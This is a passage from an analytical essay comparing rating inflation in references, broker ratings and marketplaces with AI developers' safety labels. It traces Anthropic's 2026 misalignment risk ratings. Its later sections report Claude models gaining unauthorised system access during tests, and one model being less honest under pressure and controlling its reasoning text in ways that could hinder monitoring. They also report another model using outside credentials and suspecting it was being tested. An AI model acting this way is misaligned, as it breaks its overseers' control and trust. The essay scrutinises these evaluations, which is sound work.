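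Star ratings also became less informative about workers. Differences between workers left about 32% of the variation in ratings unexplained in 2007 and 70% in 2016. This calculation assumes that workers' abilities varied as much in 2016 as in 2007. If weak workers had left the site, the remaining ones would have been more alike, and the unexplained share would have risen even with honest ratings.

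Marketplace star ratings lost information because they were compressed into a narrower range and because four stars came to describe worse work than before. Employers picked up this new norm without anyone rewriting the definition of four stars. *Inflation in Reputation Systems?* reports similar learning on another platform, where newcomers were less likely to inflate ratings until they had settled into the community.

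Marketplaces have had mixed success in resisting rating inflation. Filippas and colleagues cite research finding that eBay's ratings became more informative after it stopped sellers from giving buyers bad ratings in return. On Airbnb, revealing both sides' reviews simultaneously reduced five-star ratings by only 1.2%. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) suggests that such fixes often fail to last because people now give the top score for average service. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* mentions a more promising experiment by Garg and Johari, in which an online labour market replaced bland labels with demanding ones such as "the best I have ever hired". Inflated ratings became significantly less common, perhaps because employers would have to lie more obviously to overpraise someone in those words.

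### Publicity, the rater's interest or a quick test?

| Vocabulary | What the rater wants | When events test a label | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' ratings | To keep clients and avoid offence | Within months | Compression, and "hold" read as "sell" |
| Terror alert | To avoid blame for a missed attack | Hardly ever | Compression, then public indifference |
| "Vigilance" | To be understood | Usually within a month or so | No clear loss |
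| Marketplace stars | To avoid harming or angering the worker | Hardly ever | Compression, and lower standards for each score |

Readers understood all four codes, so publicity can't explain why only one lasted. The effect of publicity depends on what becomes public. When the marketplace published workers' private scores, it exposed the people being rated, and employers became less candid. NASD instead exposed the raters by making brokers publish how often they said "buy", and the brokers became less generous, at least for a while.

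A quick, visible test isn't enough either. Anyone can check a "buy" against the share price a few months later, yet three-quarters of recommendations in 2000 were buys. This may be partly because a single bad recommendation is easily forgotten among hundreds, particularly when other firms made the same mistake. Analysts do suffer for bad top picks, which are fewer and more conspicuous. A test therefore seems to discipline raters mainly when they suffer for being wrong. The share-price test may also have helped preserve the order of the brokers' labels.

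The rater's interest is the explanation that best fits the four cases. In the three where the labels decayed, the people choosing them had a reason to avoid part of the scale, while Trichet wanted traders to understand him. But "vigilance" was also tested soon after he said it, and he controlled the outcome, so this one success isn't enough to tell which of these three factors mattered most.

Product reviews are a better comparison, because they are as public as ratings of freelancers and later events are no more likely to show whether they were right. The main difference is that a customer reviewing a product doesn't have to worry about hurting someone's feelings or job prospects. Filippas and colleagues note that scores on product review sites are lower and more spread out, and in some cases fall over time. The keenest customers tend to buy a product first, which explains part of that fall,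 but freelancers' scores rose over time.

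## What words do AI developers use, and what pressures act on them?

Like brokers, terror-alert officials and people who hired freelancers online, AI developers have reasons to avoid part of their rating scale, but those reasons depend on the kind of label. A capability threshold describes what a model could do without restraints. A risk rating describes how much danger remains with safeguards in place, and an evidential hedge describes what the testers couldn't establish. A developer can therefore report that a model has crossed a serious capability threshold and still rate its risk as low without contradicting itself.

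### Capability thresholds

METR compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta and xAI, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the policies describe levels of model ability that would pose severe risk without new safeguards. Developers then compare their test results with these descriptions.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. High capability "could amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while Critical capability could open "unprecedented new pathways". OpenAI applies these levels separately to each field. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary, lists the fields as biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

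Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can release a model with "High" capability once it judges that it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so "High capability" doesn't mean "high risk".

*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools and access, it can find new weaknesses in "many well-protected systems" and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI gives no number for "many" and no test for "well-protected". The framework's April 2025 version was more precise about self-improvement. One way to reach Critical was to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. These definitions may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after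 the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google DeepMind's main label is the Critical Capability Level, or CCL. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines it as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way. For cyber attacks, this means giving attackers enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google does not quantify "severe" and admits that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

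Google also sets an alert threshold for each CCL, to warn that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. If a model sets off the alert, Google works out how close the model is to the CCL and plans a response. It may add new safeguards, or it may adjust the alert threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk remains acceptable. An outsider who hears only that a model reached an alert threshold therefore learns little until Google reveals what it did next.

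Anthropic's best-known labels, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), once described both models and safeguards but now describe only safeguards. "ASL-3", for example, means a set of protections that Anthropic already has in place. The company uses written thresholds for dangerous abilities, and it calls the two for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons of a known kind. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes in company documents, links the name CB-2 to a threshold that Anthropic revised in May 2026.

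To meet the current CB-2 definition, a model would have to let a well-resourced team do work that otherwise requires one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic gives rough figures in footnotes, where "small number" could mean hundreds and "well-resourced" could mean a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development has more precise numbers. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation.

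Anthropic illustrates the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, which multiplies the effective scale of training by 9. Two such years would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. If developers achieve roughly that gain in one year, progress has doubled in speed.

Much of this threshold depends on judgment, despite its apparent precision. Anthropic has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, and how much of any speed-up came from automation rather than extra staff or computing power. It must also judge whether the trend is likely to accelerate further. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

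Meta's 2025 framework started from outcomes, while xAI's used test scores as conditions for release. Meta called a model "critical" if it would uniquely enable a catastrophic scenario, and said it would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk. xAI required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone can check a score against limits like these, but they aren't necessarily strict, since a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would have met the MASK condition.

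| Label | What the developer says it will do | Number or test |
|---|---|---|
| High (OpenAI) | Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Written definition for each field |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Also reduce the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release | Mostly written definitions, with a fivefold speed-up for self-improvement |
| Alert threshold (Google) | Assess how close the model is to the CCL and plan a response | Test results and expert judgment |
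| CCL (Google) | Write a safety case and get internal approval before outside release | Written definition without figures |
| CB-1 (Anthropic) | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Written definition |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | Extend such protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Written definition with rough figures |
| Automated R&D (Anthropic) | Log and analyse all critical development work, and submit Risk Reports to outside review | Fivefold cost limit or doubled progress |

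None of Anthropic's three thresholds automatically stops development or release. Anthropic publishes its own plans alongside a stricter list of measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It does promise to delay development in a few situations, such as when it clearly leads every competitor, has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

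Google's duties also depend partly on its competitors. When it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. The Berlin judges in the receptionist's case reasoned similarly when they compared her grade with the grades other employees usually got. Under such a rule, Google might need stronger safeguards when it leads the industry than when it releases an equally capable model a year after everyone else.

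### Risk ratings

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated four threats. The risk from automated research was "very low". The risks from sabotage by AI models and from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons were "very low but not negligible". The risk from novel weapons was "low", with "substantial uncertainty".

Novel weapons got the highest rating even though Anthropic thought its best model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't yet help a well-resourced team make them. The model already had "high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge" relevant to known weapons, and Anthropic relied on safeguards against that risk. Anthropic probably rated novel weapons higher because they could do far more damage and because it considered the threat "inherently uncertain". If so, the rating combines how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be and how sure Anthropic is of its own answer,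 and a reader can't separate the three from the word "low".

The report also discusses two kinds of risk. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's models add to the danger from other developers' models. Absolute risk is the danger if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. If five companies sold equally dangerous models, for example, removing one might hardly make the world safer, so each company's marginal risk could be very low while the absolute risk was high. Yet the summary table has only one rating per threat.

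None of the four ratings comes with a probability. Anthropic does quantify severity. The sabotage it worries about would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 10% to 15%. But it doesn't say whether "very low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million.

The missing numbers matter more when an assessment combines several verbal estimates. Headings in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describe one kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely" and the resulting harm as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". According to Zvi, Anthropic multiplies the probability that a type of misalignment exists by the harm it would be expected to cause and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The formula makes sense, but verbal estimates are hard to multiply. If two readers' interpretations of each of the three estimates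 differ by a factor of three, their final answers can differ by a factor of 27.

A risk rating doesn't automatically oblige Anthropic to do anything to its models, but the company must explain why the benefits justify the risk. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, then decide what happens next. If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk is high and partly justifies going ahead by pointing to its competitors, it must also analyse those competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. These extra requirements give the people who draft the report a small reason to prefer a "low" rating.

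Google's equivalent is a decision on whether the remaining risk is "acceptable". Google releases a model that has reached a CCL only after deciding that it is, so every such model on the market has the same rating. A reader learns nothing from the word except that Google released the model. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" has the same problem. A separate OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

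### Evidential hedges

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model still in development. The company promised more testing and security and slowed its work on Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's hedged wording served as a provisional label until September 1, when the company concluded after further evaluation that Astra met the Critical threshold.

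Google's definition of one of its Tracked Capability Levels includes a hedge. These levels cover dangers that may arise below a CCL. A model reaches this one when it is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then has to reassess the risk periodically.

Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research. But it also wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage report for any new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without saying that the model had crossed the threshold.

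As with German references, the burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is unclear. A hedge such as "cannot rule out" has consequences only if the developer has to show that a danger is absent. With Astra, OpenAI treated unclear evidence as a reason for caution, but the hedge would have had no effect if OpenAI had required proof of danger before acting.

A tester could honestly write "cannot rule out" whether she thought there was a 5% or a 60% chance that a model had crossed a threshold. The phrase also depends on the quality of the test, since a weak test can't rule out much. As models improve, tests that once cleared them easily will no longer do so, and more system cards will probably contain the phrase. Several companies already used it for biological weapons in 2025. If it appears for every leading model, readers will need to know how close each model came to the threshold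 and how good the test was.

### How specific are the commitments?

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

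The researchers also calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% for governance, against a median of 20%, but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, against a median of 17%. The researchers suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet.

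Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company could say it accepts at most a one-in-100,000 chance per year of contributing to an attack that kills a thousand people. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without an explicit tolerance still sets one implicitly through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't examine it or easily notice when it loosens. They also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps like pausing development.

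The researchers scored written commitments, so an 18% score doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what it should. It may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers checked whether a commitment existed, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgment. They took their ideal from an earlier paper that one of them, Siméon Campos, co-wrote. Anthropic and Google have replaced the frameworks that the researchers scored.

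The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw makes a similar complaint in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, calling the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks". Bengio and colleagues, who wrote the report, emphasise that evidence about AI risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess, which helps explain why benchmarks are scarce.

Developers can reasonably object to putting numbers on everything, because a figure such as "0.3% risk of catastrophe" could look more precise than it is. The Bundesarbeitsgericht rejected the electrician's table of grades partly for that reason. The objection is stronger against risk estimates than against risk tolerances, because a company that can't measure a risk accurately may still be able to decide how much risk it would accept.

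### Who wants a milder label, and who wants a graver one?

A German employer who writes a reference gains little from the departing employee's later success. An AI developer assesses a product it wants to sell, which makes it more like an employee who drafts her own reference. Anthropic's CEO, who is also responsible for the company's revenue, is one of the two people who give final approval to a Risk Report.

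German employees go to court over grades that are too low, but critics of AI developers usually object that a label is too mild or a safeguard too weak. A developer may also face a fine in California for violating its own framework. If fear of lawsuits is the main cause of high German grades, this difference should make AI labels less prone to inflation. If the main cause is that a good grade does the writer no harm and pleases someone, AI labels are more prone to inflation, because the developer who writes the label is also the one it pleases.

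#### Reasons to choose a milder label

Labeling a model a serious risk can cost its developer sales. After OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, it limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some customers would therefore get a weaker product than OpenAI could have sold them.

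Safeguards also take resources. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs. A developer short of chips has to take that capacity from customers or research. In its framework, Google openly weighs security against "costs to innovation", and recommends a lower security level for cyber capabilities partly for that reason.

Release dates put testers under pressure just as they have to decide. Zvi expects developers to rationalise as they rush to release models. He predicts that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act if a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good release decisions so far. In his view, the exact wording of a threshold matters less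 than the judgment of the people applying it, which is a problem for readers who have only the wording.

Competition adds to all of these pressures. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The argument may be right, but any developer can use it to justify releasing almost any model.

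#### Reasons to choose a graver label

Liability, by contrast, discourages low ratings. If a disaster followed a "very low" rating, lawyers and journalists would quote the rating against the company, much as a German court held an employer to its earlier description of a worker as honest and conscientious. A developer that says it can't rule out a danger has some protection whether or not the danger materializes. US officials had a similar reason to keep the terror alert at yellow.

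Developers also benefit from a reputation for caution. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that its safety measures could keep up. A pause like this costs revenue, so it is more convincing evidence of caution than a label alone.

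Labels that warn of dangerous capabilities can also work as advertising. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed", and in the next sentence announced that it was the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A bank that wants to find flaws in its own software may see the definition of Critical as a reason to buy the model. But publicity probably wasn't OpenAI's main motive, because the company could have praised the model's hacking ability without applying a label that obliged it to slow down and restrict access.

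Only capability thresholds have this advertising value. A developer may profit from saying that its model can do extraordinary things, but hardly from saying that the model is likely to cause a catastrophe. The most convenient combination for the developer is a grave capability label with a mild risk rating, which presents the model as powerful and the company as competent. That combination may also be correct if the safeguards work. Still, a "low" risk rating deserves more scepticism than a "Critical" capability label, because the commercial pressures on risk ratings are the most clearly one-sided.

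### One text for every reader

Regulators, customers and critics can all read the same system card. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, an added audience can make a writer more or less honest, and developers face both effects. An alarming description may put off customers, while regulators or critics can punish a reassuring one that turns out to be false. Investors read the text too. In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its framework ahead of its stock-market listing.

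Developers have private channels for telling some readers more than others, so they don't need a secret code. According to Axios, OpenAI told the White House about its plans to delay Astra. Anthropic removes sensitive passages from its public Risk Reports but shares the complete version with at least 200 employees, and it has promised to disclose the existence of each redaction. A German employer had to fit the polite message and the real one into the same sentence, whereas a developer can leave the real one out of the public version. An outsider who understands every phrase may therefore still lack the decisive facts.

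### Where the comparison with job references fails

AI developers' labels are difficult to compare because each company has its own scale and can revise it, whereas German employers share one scale that none of them can rewrite. Google's *Critical* Capability Level sounds like OpenAI's Critical, but its definition, a "heightened risk of severe harm", appears closer to OpenAI's High. But there are few developers and they publish repeatedly, so a reader can learn how each one uses its words, which a recruiter can rarely do with the companies whose references she reads.

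Outsiders are also taking a larger part in assessing AI models. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and on what the assessors may publish. German references have no equivalent outsider who watches the employee work and then comments on the grade.

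Outsiders can check some labels better than others. Once a model is on sale, independent researchers can test whether it finds security flaws as well as the Critical label implies, although safeguards may block some of the tests. They can't test a "very low" label for catastrophic risk in the same way.

The crowding at the top of the German satisfaction scale looks like inflation, because there is no reason to think that employees improved so quickly that nearly all of them came to deserve a "good". AI models do improve that quickly. If every leading model soon has High capability in cybersecurity, the label will no longer distinguish between them, even if OpenAI has applied it honestly and never changed the definition. Because the models themselves would have improved, the remedy would be to add a higher threshold rather than to grade more strictly.

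## Has Anthropic's risk rating moved when the evidence moved?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models by one step, from "very low" to "low". During that time its models became much more capable, and some of them broke into other organisations' computers during tests. Anthropic doesn't appear to have defined either rating, so it is hard to judge whether one step was enough.

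OpenAI and Google don't seem to publish a comparable series of ratings, only the verdict that a model is safe enough to release. So Anthropic is the only one of the three whose summary verdict readers can follow from one document to the next.

The table gives Anthropic's own wording, except in the last row, where the rating comes from a Help Net Security article of November 2026.

| Date | Model or report | Rating of misalignment risk |
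|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | "very low, but not completely negligible" |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | "very low, but higher than for previous models" |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, summary | "low" |
| June 9 | The same system card, detailed section | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
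| June 25 | The same system card, corrected summary | "very low" |
| August 14 | Risk Report on all models | "low" |
| September 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | "low" |

The risk did not rise when "completely" disappeared in February. In the full pilot report, Anthropic (2025) had described the same risk as "not completely negligible" in the summary and "not negligible" a few pages later. In the blog post announcing the report, Bowman and colleagues wrote "not fully negligible". Someone used to German references might look for meaning in these variations, since adding "full" to "satisfaction" raises a German grade, but they seem to be accidents of drafting.

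The rows also don't rate exactly the same thing. The threat in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 included "more innocent mistakes" by a model in a high-stakes situation. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, excluded "honest mistakes" but counted harmful side effects of misaligned actions.

### How much can change while the rating stays "very low"?

In the pilot, Anthropic rated the risk "very low" because Opus 4 had limited abilities and no consistent dangerous goals, it resembled earlier models that Anthropic knew well, and the company had some monitoring and security in place. Anthropic wrote that the risk could increase substantially if any one of these factors became substantially weaker.

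By April 2026 at least two of them were weaker. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, but Mythos Preview was highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was also bigger than the jumps between previous releases, so Anthropic put less weight on the new model's resemblance to older ones. The company had also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It didn't think these errors posed a serious danger with Mythos Preview, but said the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

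Some of the evidence suggested lower risk. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and had improved its monitoring, so "very low" may still have been correct. But the argument for that rating had changed a good deal, and readers could see this only from the added phrase "but higher than for previous models".

That addition is useful because it shows which way the risk moved, but it doesn't show how far. Anthropic used nearly the same wording again in June. The risk could rise with several models in a row and still be rated "very low" each time, and outsiders wouldn't know how close it was to the next rating up.

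Anthropic also dropped one of the few descriptions that gave its risk terms some concrete meaning. In February it described two hypothetical situations. Serious sabotage would be "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, and "highly plausible" if models did important technical work with as little oversight as senior employees get. In April Anthropic kept the first description, but in the second it said only that the likelihood would be "higher". This may have been ordinary editing, and in both versions the likelihood also depended on the model's goals and on monitoring. Still, Anthropic introduced the weaker wording with a model that it used more autonomously than any before it.

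#### The April edits

Outside criticism led Anthropic to change the April document, but not the rating. In the April 7 version, Anthropic wrote that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path" to doing so. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, objected that the sentence seemed incorrect or misleading if much more powerful AI might arrive within five years. He thought Anthropic should either describe future risk accurately or not comment on it.

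Anthropic replied that it had been thinking only of the specific failures it had found in Mythos Preview, and on April 10 it rewrote the sentence to make that explicit. It also weakened the claim, which now describes a path to "significant improvement" instead of a path to keeping risks low.

A rating of "very low" is much harder to prove wrong than the specific sentence Greenblatt examined.

### The June correction

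On June 9, Anthropic wrote in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its assessment "remains that risk is low". Its previous assessment had been "very low", and the detailed section of the same document also said "very low". Anthropic corrected the summary on June 25 to match the detailed section.

The mistake is easy to understand, because "low" is both a step on Anthropic's scale and an ordinary adjective that also describes a very low risk. In February, Anthropic itself had summed up its four ratings by saying that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", although it had rated three of the four "very low" or "very low but not negligible". German employers can't shorten their ratings this way, because changing "to our full satisfaction" to "to our satisfaction" lowers the grade.

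The correction shows that Anthropic thought the difference worth fixing. Someone who had seen only the uncorrected summary would have thought the rating was "low" in both June and August, and missed the one real change in the series.

### Why did the rating go up in August?

Two announcements came shortly before it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models could reach the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all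 these tests, the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

Anthropic published its Risk Report ten days after the second announcement. The report officially covers the period up to July 15, but the company let later news affect the rating. Anthropic hadn't yet reviewed the transcripts from the institute's test.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved its rating from "very low" to "low" in response to these incidents. But Anthropic didn't say it had found the models more dangerous than it had thought. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, again attributed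 the change to "increased uncertainty".

#### Can uncertainty alone justify a higher rating?

It can, particularly for a rare disaster. Suppose Anthropic's safety argument implies a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, but the chance would be one in 20 if it isn't. These numbers are invented. If Anthropic is 99% sure of the argument, the overall risk is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.15%.

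Then some models do things that the argument's supporters hadn't expected, and confidence in it falls to 90%. The overall risk becomes

0.90 × 0.001 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.59%.

The risk is now about four times as high, even though the argument itself still gives one in 1,000. So Anthropic could believe, without contradicting itself, that its arguments supported "very low" and that "low" was the better rating.

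The drawback is that a reader who sees only the label can't work out what went into it. A rating of "low" could mean that Anthropic has good evidence of a 0.6% risk, or that it thinks the risk is probably 0.1% but has lost some confidence in its reasoning. The first would be a reason to add safeguards or restrict the models, and the second a reason to investigate further, after which the rating might fall again. Anthropic did explain in words which of the two it meant.

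Zvi doubted that Anthropic's arguments supported "very low". The August report rates the risk from engineered misalignment, which someone builds into a model on purpose, as "low". Since that is part of the total risk, the total can't be less than "low". He considered "very low" misleading at best and was inclined to call the risk "medium". Reading the report made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected Anthropic's best arguments to be stronger.

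Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft report misrepresented anything. In its review, which Anthropic published, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also found one section more reassuring than the full record justified. Mythos 5 is one of the models under assessment, as it pointed out at the start, so its review is weak evidence about the quality of the report, though better evidence that the label didn't follow automatically from the tests.

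#### Evidence that arrived late

Anthropic found the three July incidents by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts. The scan missed a fourth, which the company discovered in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. A later assessment by Anthropic (2026) dates it to January 2026 and identifies the model as an early version of Opus 4.6. In February 2026, Anthropic had rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible" without knowing about the incident.

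Anthropic might have given the same rating in February if it had known about the break-in. One break-in during a faulty test doesn't show that a model would sabotage its developer. But the delay in discovering it shows that a steady rating could mean either that nothing relevant has happened or that something has and nobody has found it yet.

#### The rating after August

Later models did better than Mythos 5 on some tests, but the risk rating didn't go back down. Mythos 5.1 showed less misaligned behavior than Mythos 5 in an automated audit, yet Anthropic rated its risk "low", up from "very low" for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.1 was also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which Anthropic took as weak evidence that it might be harder to monitor.

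Help Net Security reported a larger improvement in November. In a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which makes its good behavior harder to interpret. The June model's lower rating makes more sense if the August step was mainly about confidence than if the rating measured only how often models misbehave in tests.

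### The rating that Anthropic changed afterwards

Anthropic's August report also revised a rating from February. The company uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. According to figures from the report cited by The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

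A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging, so nobody was reviewing this traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors couldn't have screened out even people with basic technical skills who wanted to build a known weapon. Anthropic thought such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors before April 2026.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real-world risk.

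Anthropic nevertheless changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The report published that month "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

This is stronger evidence that the label works than the August rise in the misalignment rating. A year without a catastrophe can't show whether "very low" was right, but an audit of the safeguards can show that the reasons for that rating were wrong. In this case an audit did, and Anthropic said so about its own published rating. A German employer wouldn't tell a recruiter six months later that an employee's "good" rating should have been "satisfactory".

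However, the revision was slow. Anthropic closed the gap in April but didn't announce the new rating until August. The June 9 system card may contain an earlier sign of the change. It described the risk from known kinds of weapons as "low but still not negligible", "for reasons discussed in our most recent Risk Report", but that report had rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Either Anthropic had already raised its estimate without announcing it, or someone had again used "low" loosely. The June 25 corrections fixed the summary's misalignment rating but not this phrase.

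### When the evidence moved and the word didn't

The rating for novel chemical and biological weapons is the clearest case of a label that stayed the same when the evidence changed. In February, Anthropic rated the risk "low" and thought Opus 4.6 couldn't yet help a well-resourced team. In June, it still rated the risk "low", although it thought that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

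One reason for Anthropic's concern was an exercise in which six biologists, each working with an expert in using language models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and two of the three teams without such a specialist produced better plans than all the teams with one. The teams had 16 hours, and independent graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. With only six teams, the ranking could be partly luck, and defending a crop differs from building a weapon. Anthropic still called the exercise the strongest sign from any single evaluation that the model might replace scarce experts.

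New safeguards could explain why the rating stayed the same. Anthropic added filters for advanced biology to the public version of the model and planned to give only vetted users full access. But it also wrote that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing it, though it didn't think states were prioritising this.

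As in April, Anthropic put the new information in the qualifier, describing the risk as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". A reader who read only the word "low" would have learned nothing about the change between February and June.

### METR's review and the missing definitions

In its May 2026 review, METR found the "very low" rating for automated research poorly supported. It criticised the rigor of the overall argument and how Anthropic interpreted its results on model use. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reaches the same conclusion.

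Anthropic believed Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research, so the rating may still be right. But an unsupported "very low" rating gives readers little more than the company's word. METR saw non-public material as well and still wasn't persuaded.

By September the word for this risk had also changed, from "very low" in February to "low". In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it would "continue to assess the model's risk as low", as if the rating had not changed. In the August report, the company had said it had become less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models. The September wording could reflect that loss of confidence, or the same loose use of "low" as in June.

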